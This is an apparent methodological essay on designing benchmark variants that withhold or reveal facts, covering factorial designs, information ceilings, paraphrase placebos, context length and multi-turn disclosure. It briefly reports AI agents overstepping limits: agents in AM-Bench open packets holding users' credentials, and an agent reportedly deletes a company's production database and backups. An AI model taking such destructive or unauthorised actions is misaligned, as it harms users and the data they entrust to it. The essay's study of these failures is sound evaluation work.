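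A version could in principle reveal either the order or the roots alone. *ReplaySCM* has versions that reveal both, only the roots, or neither, but none that reveals only the order. Its results therefore show how much hiding the roots lowers scores when the order is also hidden, and may not apply when a system knows the order. An order-only version would need some care to build, because the generating program puts the three roots first in the order, and a system that knew this could read them from the list.

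Crossing $k$ facts, each either present or absent, takes $2^k$ versions, so each added fact doubles the number. *Are LLMs Vulnerable to Preference-Undermining Attacks (PUA)?* (2026) crosses two settings of a system-level factor with four manipulative features of the user's message, which gives 32 prompts for every task. With all 32, one can average the effect of each feature over all the combinations of the others.

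Huang and colleagues limited the number of versions by changing only one kind of information at a time. With seven versions, 48 tasks, 20 combinations of model and agent software, and three repeats, they needed 20,160 runs. Testing every combination of complete, ambiguous or missing goal, context and constraints would have taken 27 versions and 77,760 runs. The smaller design measures the effect of each gap when everything else is clear. For example, unclear context increased token use by an average of 66,600 per run. However, this design cannot show whether an unclear goal does more damage when the constraints are unclear too.

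Designers with many facts and a small budget can run a selected fraction of the combinations, find the few facts that matter, and then test every combination of only those facts. *TCARD* describes a way to select the combinations when a prompt can hold only a limited number of components, and applies it to school mathematics problems with 21 evaluation runs in total. However, a small fraction of the combinations cannot reveal every interaction between facts.

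### How many levels to build

Two versions are enough to measure how much one fact changes a system's score. More versions are useful for finding where in the series the score changes, or for testing systems that score near zero on the hardest version.

*Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) uses eleven levels, the most of any study so far. The levels range from none of a worked solution to all of it, in steps of 10%. In one series, models saw the beginning of the solution, and each level extended it. In the other, they saw the whole solution with a random share of the words masked, and each level masked fewer.

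Accuracy rose smoothly in both series, but it climbed steadily with masking and moved little with truncation until most of the solution was visible. A designer who tested only the first half of a solution might conclude that the solution was useless to the model. Testing none, half and all of it would show that the gain comes in the second half, but not where in that half.

The intermediate levels also made it possible to measure weak models. On a set of school mathematics problems, models trained with less than about $10^{22}$ arithmetic operations scored close to zero without a hint. With half the words visible, every model trained with at least $9 \times 10^{18}$ operations scored above 7%. An easier version of this kind might have shown whether the two weakest models in Batzoglou's test could use the order at all.

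These levels differ in the amount of text, so they don't isolate particular facts. The step from 60% to 70% of a solution may reveal a key idea in one problem and a routine calculation in another. That suited van Adrichem and colleagues, who wanted to predict how larger models would score. To find out which fact helps, a designer should place each level where the solution introduces a new idea, even if that spaces the levels unevenly.

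Every added level also divides the total effect into smaller steps, which are harder to measure. If a 30-point effect splits evenly into three steps, measuring each 10-point step with the same relative precision takes about nine times as many problems. In Batzoglou's results, for example, DeepSeek V4 Pro fitted seven more problems with the coarse order of the Block-order version than with the full order, although it had less information. With 100 problems and one stored answer for each, that difference could easily be chance. Unless the intermediate levels are themselves of interest, it is usually better to use the same number of runs to test more problems at the two extremes.

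### Checking the versions before running a model

Carefully matched versions can still fail to answer the designer's question. *Beyond Local Accuracy* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to find this out without running a model. The designer writes down several ways a system might behave and works out the answers each would produce in every version. If two behaviours call for different conclusions but would produce the same answers, the versions cannot settle the question. More runs would only measure the same ambiguous result more precisely.

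Luo and colleagues tested whether a model changes its answer exactly when it should. Their problems ask whether a statement is true, false or unknown, given a set of logical rules. Each problem has an original form, a "target" edit that changes the correct answer, and a "sham" edit that leaves it the same. They assigned the letters A, B and C to the three answers in all six possible ways. They recorded both the letter the model wrote and the letter it gave the highest probability. This makes 3 × 6 × 2 = 36 possible observations, or cells, per problem.

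They then defined seven simple behaviours, one of which is ideal. The others include repeating the original answer after every edit, changing the answer after any edit, always choosing the same letter, and failing only when the model has to write the letter. All seven give the correct answer in the cell that tests only the original problem, so accuracy on that cell cannot distinguish the ideal behaviour from the other six. Adding the target edit leaves three that still look ideal, adding the sham edit leaves two, and using all 36 cells leaves none.

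A designer can also use this method to find the smallest sufficient set of cells. For each pair of behaviours that call for different conclusions, the designer lists the cells in which their answers differ. A set is sufficient if it contains at least one cell from every list. For these seven behaviours, two cells were enough, and 26 different pairs of cells worked. In each of these 26 pairs, one cell uses the target edit and takes the answer from the letter the model writes, and the other uses the sham edit and takes the answer from the letter probabilities.

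The same check works for the puzzle with four switches. Suppose the question is whether the fact in the hint raises the score. A system might use the fact, work the rule out anyway, try harder whenever the prompt has an extra sentence, or ignore the hint. Besides the plain and hinted versions, the designer is considering a *placebo version*, which adds a sentence of the same length but no useful fact. The number of correct predictions out of eight might be:

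| Behaviour | Plain | Placebo | Hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| uses the fact | 5 | 5 | 8 |
| works out the rule anyway | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| tries harder after any extra sentence | 5 | 8 | 8 |
| ignores the hint | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Comparing the placebo and hinted versions shows whether the system used the fact, because only a system that uses it scores 5 on the placebo version and 8 on the hinted one. The first and third behaviours both score 5 on the plain version and 8 on the hinted one, so comparing those two versions cannot distinguish them. The designer needs the plain version only to tell the second behaviour from the third, and the fact did not raise the score in either case.

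The check applies to scoring rules as well as versions. In *ReplaySCM*, one system might do equally well with and without the order. Another might find fewer true models without it, but more wrong models that fit the training tables. If scores depended only on those tables, both systems could show no change. Scoring on the held-out worlds can distinguish them.

The method's main weakness is that the designer has to think of the behaviours. Luo and colleagues note that their two cells are sufficient only for the seven behaviours they defined, and that other behaviours might require more cells. In the puzzle, a system might try whichever switches a sentence mentions. If the placebo sentence contains no switch numbers, such a system would look exactly like one that understands the hint. To tell them apart, the designer would need a placebo that mentions switches 1 and 3 without saying that they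 matter.

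## Keeping the right answer the same in every version

Withholding a fact can make a problem harder, but it can also leave the problem with no single right answer. If several answers fit everything the system can see, even a perfect reasoner has to guess between them, and the scorer will mark some of those guesses wrong. Part of the drop in score would then occur with any solver, so it wouldn't be evidence of a weakness in the system being tested.

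### How many rules fit the lamp puzzle

A rule for four switches assigns "on" or "off" to each of the 16 settings, so there are $2^{16}$ = 65,536 possible rules. The table gives the lamp's state for eight settings. The lamp could be on or off in each of the other eight, so $2^8$ = 256 rules fit the table. For any missing setting, half of these rules assign "on" and half assign "off". A solver that treats all rules as equally likely can only guess, and on average gets 50% of the missing settings right.

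The hint "Only switches 1 and 3 affect the lamp" leaves 16 possible rules, because those two switches have four combinations and the lamp can be on or off for each. The table contains all four combinations, so only one rule fits. The same solver's expected score therefore rises from 50% to 100%, even though its reasoning is perfect in both versions.

Most solvers would not treat all rules as equally likely, though. The program that makes these puzzles always picks exactly two switches, and a solver that has this information can find the rule without the hint.

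In an intermediate case, the solver knows that at most three switches matter. Three rules then fit the table. One is the true rule, and the other two are "on when switch 1 is on and exactly one of switches 2 and 4 is on" and "on when switch 3 is off and exactly one of switches 2 and 4 is on". If the three are equally likely, the solver does best by predicting "off" every time, which is right for six of the eight missing settings under each rule.

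### Ceilings

The *ceiling* of a version is the best expected score any solver could reach with the information the version gives. As the lamp puzzle shows, the ceiling depends on what the solver knows about the generating process, so a designer also has to state how much the solver is assumed to know. It is safest to assume that the solver knows the process completely. A system can then beat the ceiling only by luck or because a withheld fact has leaked.

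*The Rational Agent Benchmark for Data Visualization* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2023) applies the same idea to charts. In its example, people decide each day whether to salt a car park. They lose 100 points if they don't salt and it freezes, and 10 points if they salt and it doesn't. The expected low is always 5°C, but the forecast is more certain on some days than others, so the chance of freezing ranges from 0.6% to 15.9%. With a chart that includes the uncertainty, the best strategy is to salt on the riskier half of the days, which loses 5.69 points a day on average. A chart of the expected temperature alone looks the same every day, and the best strategy is then never to salt, which loses 7.96 points. The second chart therefore lowers the best possible average score by 2.27 points a day, however carefully people read it. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) uses a difference of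 this kind to define the value of a piece of information.

Revealing a fact can't lower the best achievable score if the scoring and permitted answers stay the same, because a solver can ignore the fact. Blackwell (1951) generalized this idea in *Comparison of Experiments*. In benchmark terms, he called one version more informative than another if a solver can do at least as well with it under every scoring rule and every set of permitted answers. He proved that this holds whenever someone could produce the other version from the fuller one without knowing the answer, for example by deleting a sentence or blurring a number.

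The converse is also true. Sherman and Stein showed this for experiments with finitely many outcomes, and Blackwell (1953) showed it without that restriction in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*. So if neither of two versions can be made from the other, each is better than the other under some scoring rule, and they don't belong on the same disclosure ladder. A designer can check a ladder by asking whether each version could be made from the one above it.

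These results apply to the best possible solver. A real system can score lower with more information, for example because a longer prompt distracts it. The results also don't directly cover a step that changes which answers are permitted. For example, *ReplaySCM* reveals the order of the variables and then rejects formulas that break that order.

### Dividing the gap

A system's *shortfall* on a version is the ceiling minus its score. Write $S_R$ and $S_H$ for its scores with the fact revealed and hidden, and $C_R$ and $C_H$ for the two ceilings. The gap between the scores is then

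$$S_R - S_H = (C_R - C_H) + [(C_H - S_H) - (C_R - S_R)].$$

The term in round brackets is how much the ceiling falls when the fact is hidden, which would lower even a perfect solver's score. The term in square brackets is the change in how far the system falls short of that ceiling.

Take the system that got all eight predictions right with the lamp hint and five without it. The gap is three predictions, and the ceiling with the hint is eight. What the gap means depends on what a solver could know about the rules:

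| What the solver knows | Rules that fit the table | Ceiling without the hint | Fall in the ceiling | Change in shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing; all rules are equally likely | 256 | 4 | 4 | −1 |
| At most three switches matter | 3 | 6 | 2 | +1 |
| Exactly two switches matter | 1 | 8 | 0 | +3 |

If the prompt says in both versions that exactly two switches matter, all three of the system's wrong predictions came from its own reasoning. If all rules are equally likely, it did better than a perfect solver would on average. That could easily be luck on a single puzzle, since a guesser gets five or more right 36% of the time. But if the system averaged five over many such puzzles, the designer should suspect that the rules were simpler than assumed or that the answers had leaked.

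A shortfall can also shrink without the system reasoning any better, if removing the hint leaves it nothing to reason about. Suppose another system gets six right with the hint and four without it. If all rules are equally likely, every way of answering averages four without the hint, so the shortfall goes from two to zero.

The same distinction matters in experiments on people. In *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024) argue that researchers can call a decision biased only if a rational person could have worked out the best decision from the information given, including how the researchers would score it. They checked 46 studies of people making decisions with AI assistance. Of these, 39 drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions, but only 10 of those 39 gave participants enough information in at least one condition.

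### Computing, sampling or bounding the ceiling

If the generating process is small enough, as in the lamp puzzle, a program can list every latent problem that fits a version, find the best answers, and calculate their average score. In other cases the design fixes the ceiling. Nothing in Singh's programming tasks indicated which of four values was right, so the ceiling was 25% for a model that had not seen the answers in training.

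For larger problems, a designer can estimate the ceiling by sampling. The designer runs the generating program many times, keeps the problems that match everything the version reveals, and finds the answers that do best across them. The designer should choose the answers on one batch of these problems and test them on another, which tends to make the estimate slightly too low. Using the same batch for both makes it too high, and a batch of one problem would always give 100%. Matching problems may also be rare. If all lamp rules are equally likely, only one draw in 256 matches the eight rows, and each further row would halve that.

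When sampling is impractical, a designer can bound the ceiling instead. It is at least as high as the expected score of any solver that uses only the information in the version. By Blackwell's result, it is no higher than the ceiling of a version that reveals more. Batzoglou's search programs give a rough lower bound. In the two pools of 250 problems, the better program had strict held-out success on 59.6% of problems with the order and 62.0% without it. GPT-5.4 succeeded on 34.4% and 29.2%. A low ceiling therefore can't explain why GPT-5.4 scored 25 points below the program in the first pool and 33 below it in the second. But the ceilings could be well above 60%, and could differ between the pools.

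Tasks written in ordinary language are harder, because nobody can list everything a user might have meant. *LHAW* instead removes information from a task, runs agents on the result several times, and checks their final states. Sometimes the agents all reach the same state, which fails the original task but correctly completes a different one. For example, removing "between the ages of 18 and 34" from a request to find users leaves a clear request to find all users. *LHAW* discards such cases because the right answer has changed.

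*LHAW* discarded 18 of its 233 shortened workplace tasks for this reason. On 15 others the agents succeeded every time, which is good evidence that the ceiling was still high. On 146 they failed every time, which is harder to interpret because the missing information may have been impossible to recover, or these agents may just not have recovered it. *LHAW* also used these labels to choose the final mix of tasks, so the average drop in score partly reflects how many of the failing tasks it included.

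### Scoring agents on rules they never saw

*AM-Bench*, from October 2026, scores agents against the intended task in every version, including any rules that the version leaves out. Its 20,160 runs pair each of five models with each of four harnesses, the programs that manage a model's context and tools. Huang and colleagues counted a run as completed if it produced the required result through the required steps, as compliant if it broke none of the intended restrictions, and as a success if it was both. The table gives the percentage of runs in each category. The last two columns concern requests for clarification, which got no reply.

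| Version | Completed | Compliant | Success | Asked for clarification | Estimated success if answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 77.0 | 98.7 | 76.5 | – | – |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9 | 94.3 | 25.0 | 13.2 | 31.6 |
| Goal missing | 13.8 | 92.5 | 12.5 | 31.8 | 36.6 |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4 | 91.7 | 27.8 | 11.7 | 34.4 |
| Context missing | 21.0 | 91.9 | 19.4 | 15.6 | 29.1 |
| Constraints ambiguous | 72.3 | 46.6 | 33.7 | 5.8 | 36.8 |
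| Constraints missing | 77.5 | 4.7 | 0.0 | 4.9 | 3.2 |

Unclear goals cut completion by 57.2 points, averaged over the ambiguous and missing versions. Much of this is probably because the highest achievable score fell. An agent that knows which file to use but not what to produce can't know that the user wants a line count. Agents completed 13.8% of the runs with the goal missing, so some goals must have been possible to guess, but nobody has worked out how many.

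Unclear constraints cut completion by only 2.1 points, which is unsurprising because an agent can finish a task without knowing what is forbidden. They cut compliance by 73.0 points, but that figure needs more careful interpretation. In one task, the agent has to find three meeting times and draft an invitation. The full version includes a ban on opening protected profiles and validation packets, along with warnings in the tool descriptions that these contain private account details and credentials. The version with missing constraints removes both the ban and the warnings, and adds an instruction to "use any readiness or validation material that appears useful." An agent that follows this instruction and opens the validation packet fails the compliance check.

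So in this task the edit both withheld a rule and invited the agent to break it. The agent could not tell from the tool's description that the packet contained credentials. By the standard of Hullman and colleagues, opening it is not evidence of poor judgement. The 73.0 points measure how much more often agents did something the user would have forbidden, after an edit that removed or blurred the ban and sometimes encouraged the action.

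A system can easily comply by doing nothing, so compliance alone can reach 100% in every version. Success is therefore the more useful measure. None of the 2,880 runs with missing constraints counted as a success, although 77.5% completed the task.

There is still a good case for using the intended task as the standard. If the evaluators enforced only the rules stated in each version, opening the packet would be a violation in the full version and acceptable in the version without the ban. Compliance in that version would stay high whatever the agents did, and leaving out the ban would appear harmless, even though opening the packet exposes the user's credentials in both versions.

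*Coding Agents Are Guessing* also keeps the intended action fixed while the instruction becomes vaguer. It describes a real case of the harm, in which an agent in 2026, reportedly working on a task for a test environment, deleted a company's production database and its backups. In the benchmark, when agents acted on an instruction that named a unique target, they did what the user intended and nothing more 67.9% of the time. With the vaguest descriptions of the target, this fell to 8.6%. If there are several old branches and the user says "the old one", an agent can see that the instruction is ambiguous and ask which branch the user means.

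The intended task is therefore the right standard for measuring the damage an omission does. To judge how well an agent handled the omission, a researcher also needs to know what the agent could have done with the information it had.

### Changing the scoring or reporting the ceiling

One remedy is to accept any answer that behaves correctly, as *ReplaySCM* does by replaying formulas, instead of comparing each answer with a fixed one. This is fairer when a correct answer can be written in many ways. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* similarly compares the state of the system before and after each run, but it also checks the commands and counts an overly broad one as a violation even if the agent used it on the right target.

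But this doesn't help if the system lacks the information to predict the behaviour. A designer could make the lamp puzzle fair in both versions by accepting any rule that fits the eight rows, which would raise both ceilings to 100%. But the system could then pass by copying the table and guessing the rest, so the puzzle would no longer test whether it had found the real rule. According to its documentation, *Coding Agents Are Guessing* has a related weakness. Each task has a single intended action, so an agent may occasionally do something defensible and get no credit.

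Reporting the ceiling next to each score leaves the task and scoring unchanged. This is the best option when a program can calculate the ceiling, since readers can then divide the gap themselves. For most agent tasks, a program can't calculate it, because the ceiling depends on how likely a user who wrote a vague request is to have meant one thing rather than another.

The third option is to give the agent credit for asking for clarification. In one *AM-Bench* run, an agent that had received no clear goal inspected the access policy for a shared directory, then asked what permissions to configure. That was a sensible response, but the run counts as not completed. But researchers can't assume that the agent asked in every unfinished run. For one pairing of model and harness, 112 runs with missing goals were compliant but unfinished, and the agent asked for clarification in only 55 of them.

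Giving systems credit for asking questions can change which one looks best. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, DeepSeek-v4 did exactly what was intended in 36.8% of runs, the highest share of any system. Claude Haiku 4.5, running in Claude Code, did so in 21.4%. But Haiku asked a question in 44.5% of runs, and DeepSeek in 1.7%. If every question counted as acceptable, Haiku would lead DeepSeek 65.9% to 38.5%.

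That rule would also give full marks to an agent that always asks. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) avoids this by mixing complete tasks with tasks that lack a detail, such as the colour of a product to buy. Asking counts as correct only if the researchers removed a detail. This penalises needless questions, but an agent that goes ahead when it could safely infer the missing detail also loses credit.

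Giving credit for questions also makes the right response a question in one version and a finished task in the other, so the difference in scores no longer measures the value of the information. A better design lets the agent ask questions in every version and answers them. The permitted actions and the intended result then stay the same across versions, and the ceiling returns to roughly its original level because any agent can get the missing fact by asking.

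The *LHAW* experiments come close to this design. A language model plays the user and answers questions about the removed information. On a set of tasks that require many tools, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 100% of the full versions in at least one of three runs. With information removed, it solved 47% when it couldn't ask questions and 78% when it could. The paper also reports the improvement per question, since questions take up the user's time. How often a model asks depends partly on the prompt. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked 266 questions when the prompt described a user waiting to help, and 124 when it described a busy executive.

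Agents in *AM-Bench* got no answers when they asked for clarification, so Huang and colleagues estimated how much answers would have helped. They replaced the result of each run in which an agent asked with the average result of the same model and harness on the full version of the task. This raised success from 12.5% to 36.6% when the goal was missing, but only from 0.0% to 3.2% when the constraints were missing. Agents rarely asked about constraints, probably because nothing in the prompt suggested there was anything to ask.

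The estimate is generous because it assumes that the reply restores everything that was missing and that the agent then works as well as it would have with the full version, and because it ignores any violation the agent committed before asking. GPT-5.2 asked questions in 97% of its runs on the same *LHAW* tasks, so the *AM-Bench* method would predict a nearly complete recovery. GPT-5.2 actually solved 74%, compared with 100% of the full versions. Some of that difference may come from the choice of tasks, because *LHAW* kept only those that GPT-5.2 and two other models had each solved at least once in three tries.

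## Separating the information from the text that carries it

The score gap between a plain and a hinted version combines the effect of the fact with the effect of the text that carries it, including any change in wording, length, order or format. Epidemiologists call this a *compound treatment*. To interpret one, researchers often assume *treatment variation irrelevance*, which means that every form of the treatment has the same effect. For example, a vaccine trial can inject people in the left or right arm if the choice makes no difference. For a hint, the assumption means that any sentence conveying the same fact would change the score by the same amount. Yang and colleagues argue that researchers usually take this for granted in experiments on prompts. If it is false, the hint has no single effect, because the effect depends on which sentence the designer wrote.

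### One problem in different words

Psychologists have shown that the wording of a problem can greatly affect how long people take to solve it. In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, a solver moves disks of different sizes between three pegs, one at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. An *isomorph* of the puzzle tells a different story with the same positions and permitted moves. In some isomorphs, monsters pass globes to one another, and in others they change the sizes of the globes they are holding. *Why Are Some Problems Hard?* (Kotovsky, Hayes and Simon, 1985) found that some versions took people 16 times as long to solve, on average, as others. Since every version had the same number of possible moves, the difference came from how each story presented the problem, including how much its rules made people hold in memory.

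Language models can be just as sensitive to a change of names. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes a program containing a function called randomNum(max, min). Despite the names, the function picks a random whole number from zero to one less than its first input, then adds the second. With inputs 10 and 2, it returns a number from 2 to 11. The model Gemma 3 27B got the range wrong in 26 of 30 responses. When the researchers renamed the inputs a and b, which doesn't change what the code does, the model got the range wrong in 1 of 30.

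The names "upper" and "lower" also triggered the error, while "multiplier" and "offset" suppressed it. This rules out the particular words "max" and "min" as the explanation and suggests that any names implying a range will mislead the model.

Smaller edits can also change scores. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) edited the questions of six multiple-choice benchmarks without changing the right answers. The worst of their typing and spacing errors lowered accuracy by an average of 6.5 points for Claude Opus 4.5 and 9.3 points for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning. Adding characters such as blank lines or quotation marks around the prompt lowered accuracy by at most 1.9 points for these two models, but by up to 21.6 for the small Llama 3.1 8B. Each figure is for the worst edit of its kind, so typical edits do less damage, and some of the loss may be chance because the researchers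 ran each version only once. Still, many disclosure effects are no larger than these losses.

### A paraphrase as a placebo

Drug trials give some patients a pill with no drug in it, to separate the effect of the drug from the effect of taking a pill. Yang and colleagues apply the same idea to prompts. They took 919 medical exam questions in which the patient's gender should not affect the answer, and swapped every gendered word. A model with 8 billion parameters changed its answer in 14.9% of cases. When they instead reworded one sentence of each question and left the gender alone, it changed its answer in 14.1% of cases. Only the difference of 0.8 points could be evidence of gender bias, and it could easily be chance (p = 0.27). For a model with 70 billion parameters, the figures were 7.4% and 6.0% (p = 0.04). Gender did seem to have some effect on that model, but most of the 7.4% would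 have appeared with any edit.

A paraphrase is a fair comparison for a targeted edit only if it changes about as much text. On one question about patient care, Llama 3.1 8B changed 6% of its answers when a paraphrase altered 5% of the tokens (words or pieces of words), and 14% when it altered 60%. Yang and colleagues therefore count the share of tokens that the targeted edit changes, then give a language model up to 50 attempts to reword the original by the same share, to within half a percentage point. For each question, they measure how much the targeted edit and the paraphrase each shift the answer probabilities, and test whether the targeted edit shifts them more on average.

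They used this method to re-examine *MedPerturb*, which had reported that changes of gender and style influenced language models more than they influenced clinicians. The data are 100 patient descriptions, each with three yes-or-no questions, such as whether the patient should visit a clinic. Two of the edits swap or remove the patient's gender, and two make the language more uncertain or more colourful. With two models and five ways of measuring change, this made 120 tests. Only five were significant after correction for the number of tests, all for colourful language and the smaller model. Neither gender edit had a detectable effect beyond that of a paraphrase.

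Weaker baselines would have made the effects of the edits look larger. In 14 of the 24 combinations of edit, question and model, the effect exceeded the chance variation between repeated runs of the original prompt, but in only two of those 14 did it also exceed the effect of a paraphrase. Yang and colleagues also tried adding a fixed sentence, "A family member came with me to the appointment." On the question of whether patients could manage at home, colourful language changed 10 percentage points more of the larger model's answers than this sentence did, but only 2 points more than a matched paraphrase. Colourful language rewrites much of the description, so adding one short sentence changes too little of the text to be a fair placebo.

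A strict baseline could also hide real effects, so they checked that theirs does not hide obvious ones. When the question was "Is this patient male?", swapping the gender changed 87% of the smaller model's answers and 96% of the larger one's. In *Bias-in-Bios*, a set of professional biographies, they asked two other models whether each person was a professor or a nurse. Changing a biography from male to female cut the odds of "professor" by about 40%, an effect far too consistent to be chance. Yet for the larger of these two models, the swap changed only 0.7 percentage points more answers than a paraphrase did, because the model was usually too confident for the shift to change its answer.

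This last result shows why it matters whether answers change from wrong to right or from right to wrong. Suppose a hint corrects ten answers out of 100 and spoils none, while a placebo corrects five and spoils five. Both change ten answers, but only the hint raises the score. To measure the disclosure effect, a designer should therefore compare average scores, and use the number of changed answers to judge how unstable the system is.

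The distinction weakens one of the null results. In *DiscrimEval*, a set of scenarios about decisions such as who should receive something, none of the 14 demographic changes tested moved the answers significantly further than a paraphrase did. But these tests ignored the direction in which answers moved. Changing the person described from white to Black raised the larger Llama model's log-odds of answering "yes" by 1.0 on average. If a paraphrase moves answers just as far but in random directions, a consistent shift towards "yes" could still be an effect of race.

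### What a paraphrase can't control for

Any paraphrase may change a text's meaning. In a patient description, a small change of emphasis can make one diagnosis more plausible than another. The paraphrase then has a real effect, and the targeted edit counts only if its effect is larger. A null result therefore does not show that the edit had no effect, only that it had no more effect than the paraphrase.

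A paraphrase can also be too mild. Romanou and colleagues found that paraphrases written by a language model lowered Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy by at most 0.4 points on average, and sometimes raised the accuracy of open models. They suggest that these paraphrases may make questions easier by putting them into more standard language. If so, subtracting the paraphrase's effect would not fully remove the harm an ordinary edit does.

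Large edits are hard to match. In the *MedPerturb* experiments, 196 edits changed more than 20% of the tokens, and Yang and colleagues could match only 43 within their tolerance. The paraphrases for the rest fell short by an average of 27 percentage points, mainly because of a few extreme rewrites. The significant results for colourful language may therefore be slightly too large.

A reworded puzzle is also about as long as the original, whereas a hint usually adds text. The placebo has to add text too, to control for this difference in length.

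### Does extra length lower scores by itself?

Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, inserted text between the facts of a problem and the question about them. When inputs were about 30,000 tokens long and consisted mostly of irrelevant essays, Llama 3.1 8B could still reproduce 970 of 1,000 exam questions word for word, but its accuracy on them fell by 24.2%. To test whether the essays were distracting the model, the researchers replaced them with blank space. They then tried *masking*, which stops the model from reading the filler but keeps the facts and the question as far apart. Scores still fell by 8 to 50 points across two small models and four tasks, so they concluded that length alone hurts performance.

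However, masking may not isolate the effect of length. Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, argues that masking leaves a long gap between positions, which does not occur in training. Liu hid a four-digit code in 32,000 tokens of text and asked small models to find it. For one model, masking the filler lowered accuracy by 46 points, while leaving it visible did not lower accuracy at all. Accuracy fell sharply when the filler contained similar sentences with other codes, and most of the drop came from sentences that gave a different code for the same item.

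Liu also tested the model on exam questions, with these results at 4,096 tokens:

| Filler | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 59.1% |
| Visible neutral text | 57.5% |
| Masked text | 53.9% |
| Blank space | 36.0% |

The last three prompts are equally long, but the loss ranges from 1.6 to 23.1 points. Blank space caused by far the largest loss, even though it looks like the most neutral filler. This model has only 1.5 billion parameters, so the sizes of these losses may not carry over to larger models.

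Larger models' scores also depend on the kind of filler. In *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs* (2026), researchers moved the target question from the end of a long prompt to the middle. With 8,000 tokens of neutral filler, the move changed the accuracy of five models by at most 4 points, though one, a Qwen model, lost about 30 points with longer filler. With 64,000 tokens of filler made of other questions, the five models lost between 22 and 94 points. When the target question was in the middle, the models were often answering the wrong question, since 76% of their wrong answers matched the answer to one of the filler questions.

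For stronger models, average scores can look stable while individual answers change. In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) put 10,000 tokens of invented words before questions from four benchmarks. Average scores changed by no more than 0.9 points for GPT-5.5 and 2.1 for GPT-5.4. But on the tenth of MMLU-Pro questions where each model's accuracy fell most, the drop was 10.0 points for GPT-5.5 and 26.2 for GPT-5.4. These figures exclude the drop that picking out the worst questions would produce by chance. Accuracy on other questions rose by similar amounts. For Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the gains outweighed the losses on one benchmark, raising its average by 8.5 points. A designer who had added a long hint instead of meaningless words might have attributed that gain to the hint's information.

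The questions that changed most were different for each model, so a designer can't remove them in advance. Testing a placebo on a small sample of problems may show that length hardly affects the average, but the designer can't use that result to correct the measured effect of a hint on problems outside that sample.

Zhang and colleagues ran these models with little or no reasoning before the answer. Extra text can also change how long a model reasons. In *Reasoning Shift*, Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026) put passages from Shakespeare before olympiad mathematics problems. The accuracy of gpt-oss-120b fell from 73.8% to 64.0%, and the model used about half as many reasoning tokens. The accuracy of Gemini 3 Flash Preview fell only from 82.8% to 80.3%. In a closer study of other models, the researchers found that irrelevant text made these models check less and stop soon after reaching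 a first answer. A few hundred tokens of such text shortened Qwen3.5-27B's reasoning by 18% on an easier set of problems. A hint might therefore lower a score by shortening the reasoning, even if it contains a useful fact.

Filler is most useful when a change in information or workload also makes the prompt longer, as the extra tables in *ReplaySCM* did. *Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing* (2026) examines why models do worse when one prompt contains many items. The researchers added irrelevant sentences to each item, raising the average item length from 136 to 326 tokens. Success rates for a given number of items stayed about the same, so length alone probably does not explain the decline.

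Filler can repeat facts instead of avoiding them. *Measuring Semantic Progress in Multi-turn Dialogue via Information Gain* (2026) tests a measure of how much an answer contributes by padding with irrelevant text, repeated content, or new relevant content. Only new relevant content raised the measure substantially. In the lamp puzzle, the filler could restate a row of the table. If that helped as much as a hint, the system might be benefiting from seeing the evidence again.

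### Revealing the facts over several turns

A version can also change the point at which the system learns a fact. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) splits complete instructions into pieces. One mathematics problem asks how long a boy will need to make 60 snowballs. In the split form, the user first asks when the boy will be ready for a snowball fight, and only later mentions how many snowballs he wants, how fast he makes them, and how fast they melt.

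The researchers compared three versions of each task: the original instruction, a reworded version split into pieces and given all at once as a list, and the same pieces revealed at most one per turn by a language model playing the user. The list serves as the placebo because it contains the rewording without the delay. Across 15 models and six tasks, scores were 4.9% lower with the list than with the original instruction, and 39% lower with one piece per turn. Rewording therefore explains little of the drop, although it mattered more for small models. In a further test on two models, splitting an instruction into just two pieces made the results much less reliable.

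The one-piece-per-turn version still changes more than timing. By the last turn, the conversation also contains the model's own earlier answers, and the simulated user has reworded the pieces again. Two more versions help separate these effects. One repeats all the earlier pieces in each turn, and the other restates everything in a final turn. The table gives average scores on four of the tasks.

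| Version | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Original instruction | 86.8 | 93.0 |
| All pieces in one list | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| One piece per turn | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| One piece per turn, repeating earlier pieces | 61.8 | 65.3 |
| One piece per turn, then all pieces restated | 66.5 | 76.6 |

For GPT-4o, restating everything at the end recovered 17.5 of the 31.8 points lost between the list and the one-piece-per-turn version. The final message contains all the facts, so the remaining 14.3-point loss must come from the conversation before it. Laban and colleagues found that models often answered too early, guessed the missing details, and then built on their wrong answers. The measured loss may be an underestimate, because a conversation counted as a success if any answer along the way was correct, whereas the list allowed only one attempt.

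A conversation might also lower scores without delaying any facts. Rodionov and colleagues tested this by giving models a complete problem after an unrelated one in the same conversation. Across five models and two benchmarks, accuracy fell by between 0.3 and 8.4 points. These models are newer than those Laban and colleagues used, and the tasks are different, so one result can't be subtracted from the other. But the losses are small compared with the earlier 39% drop, so a second turn alone probably doesn't explain most of it. To measure the effect of delay in a current model, a designer would need to run both kinds of conversation on the same problems.

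Delaying information can also change which models appear to be better. Yan, Sawada and Goyal (2025), in *Cascaded Information Disclosure for Generalized Evaluation of Problem Solving Capabilities*, first showed models a multiple-choice question without its options. GPT-4o, which did not see the question, then picked the option that best matched each model's written answer. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the gap between the best and worst of six models shrank from 37.4 points to 12.1. Yan and colleagues conclude that standard tests exaggerate the differences between models.

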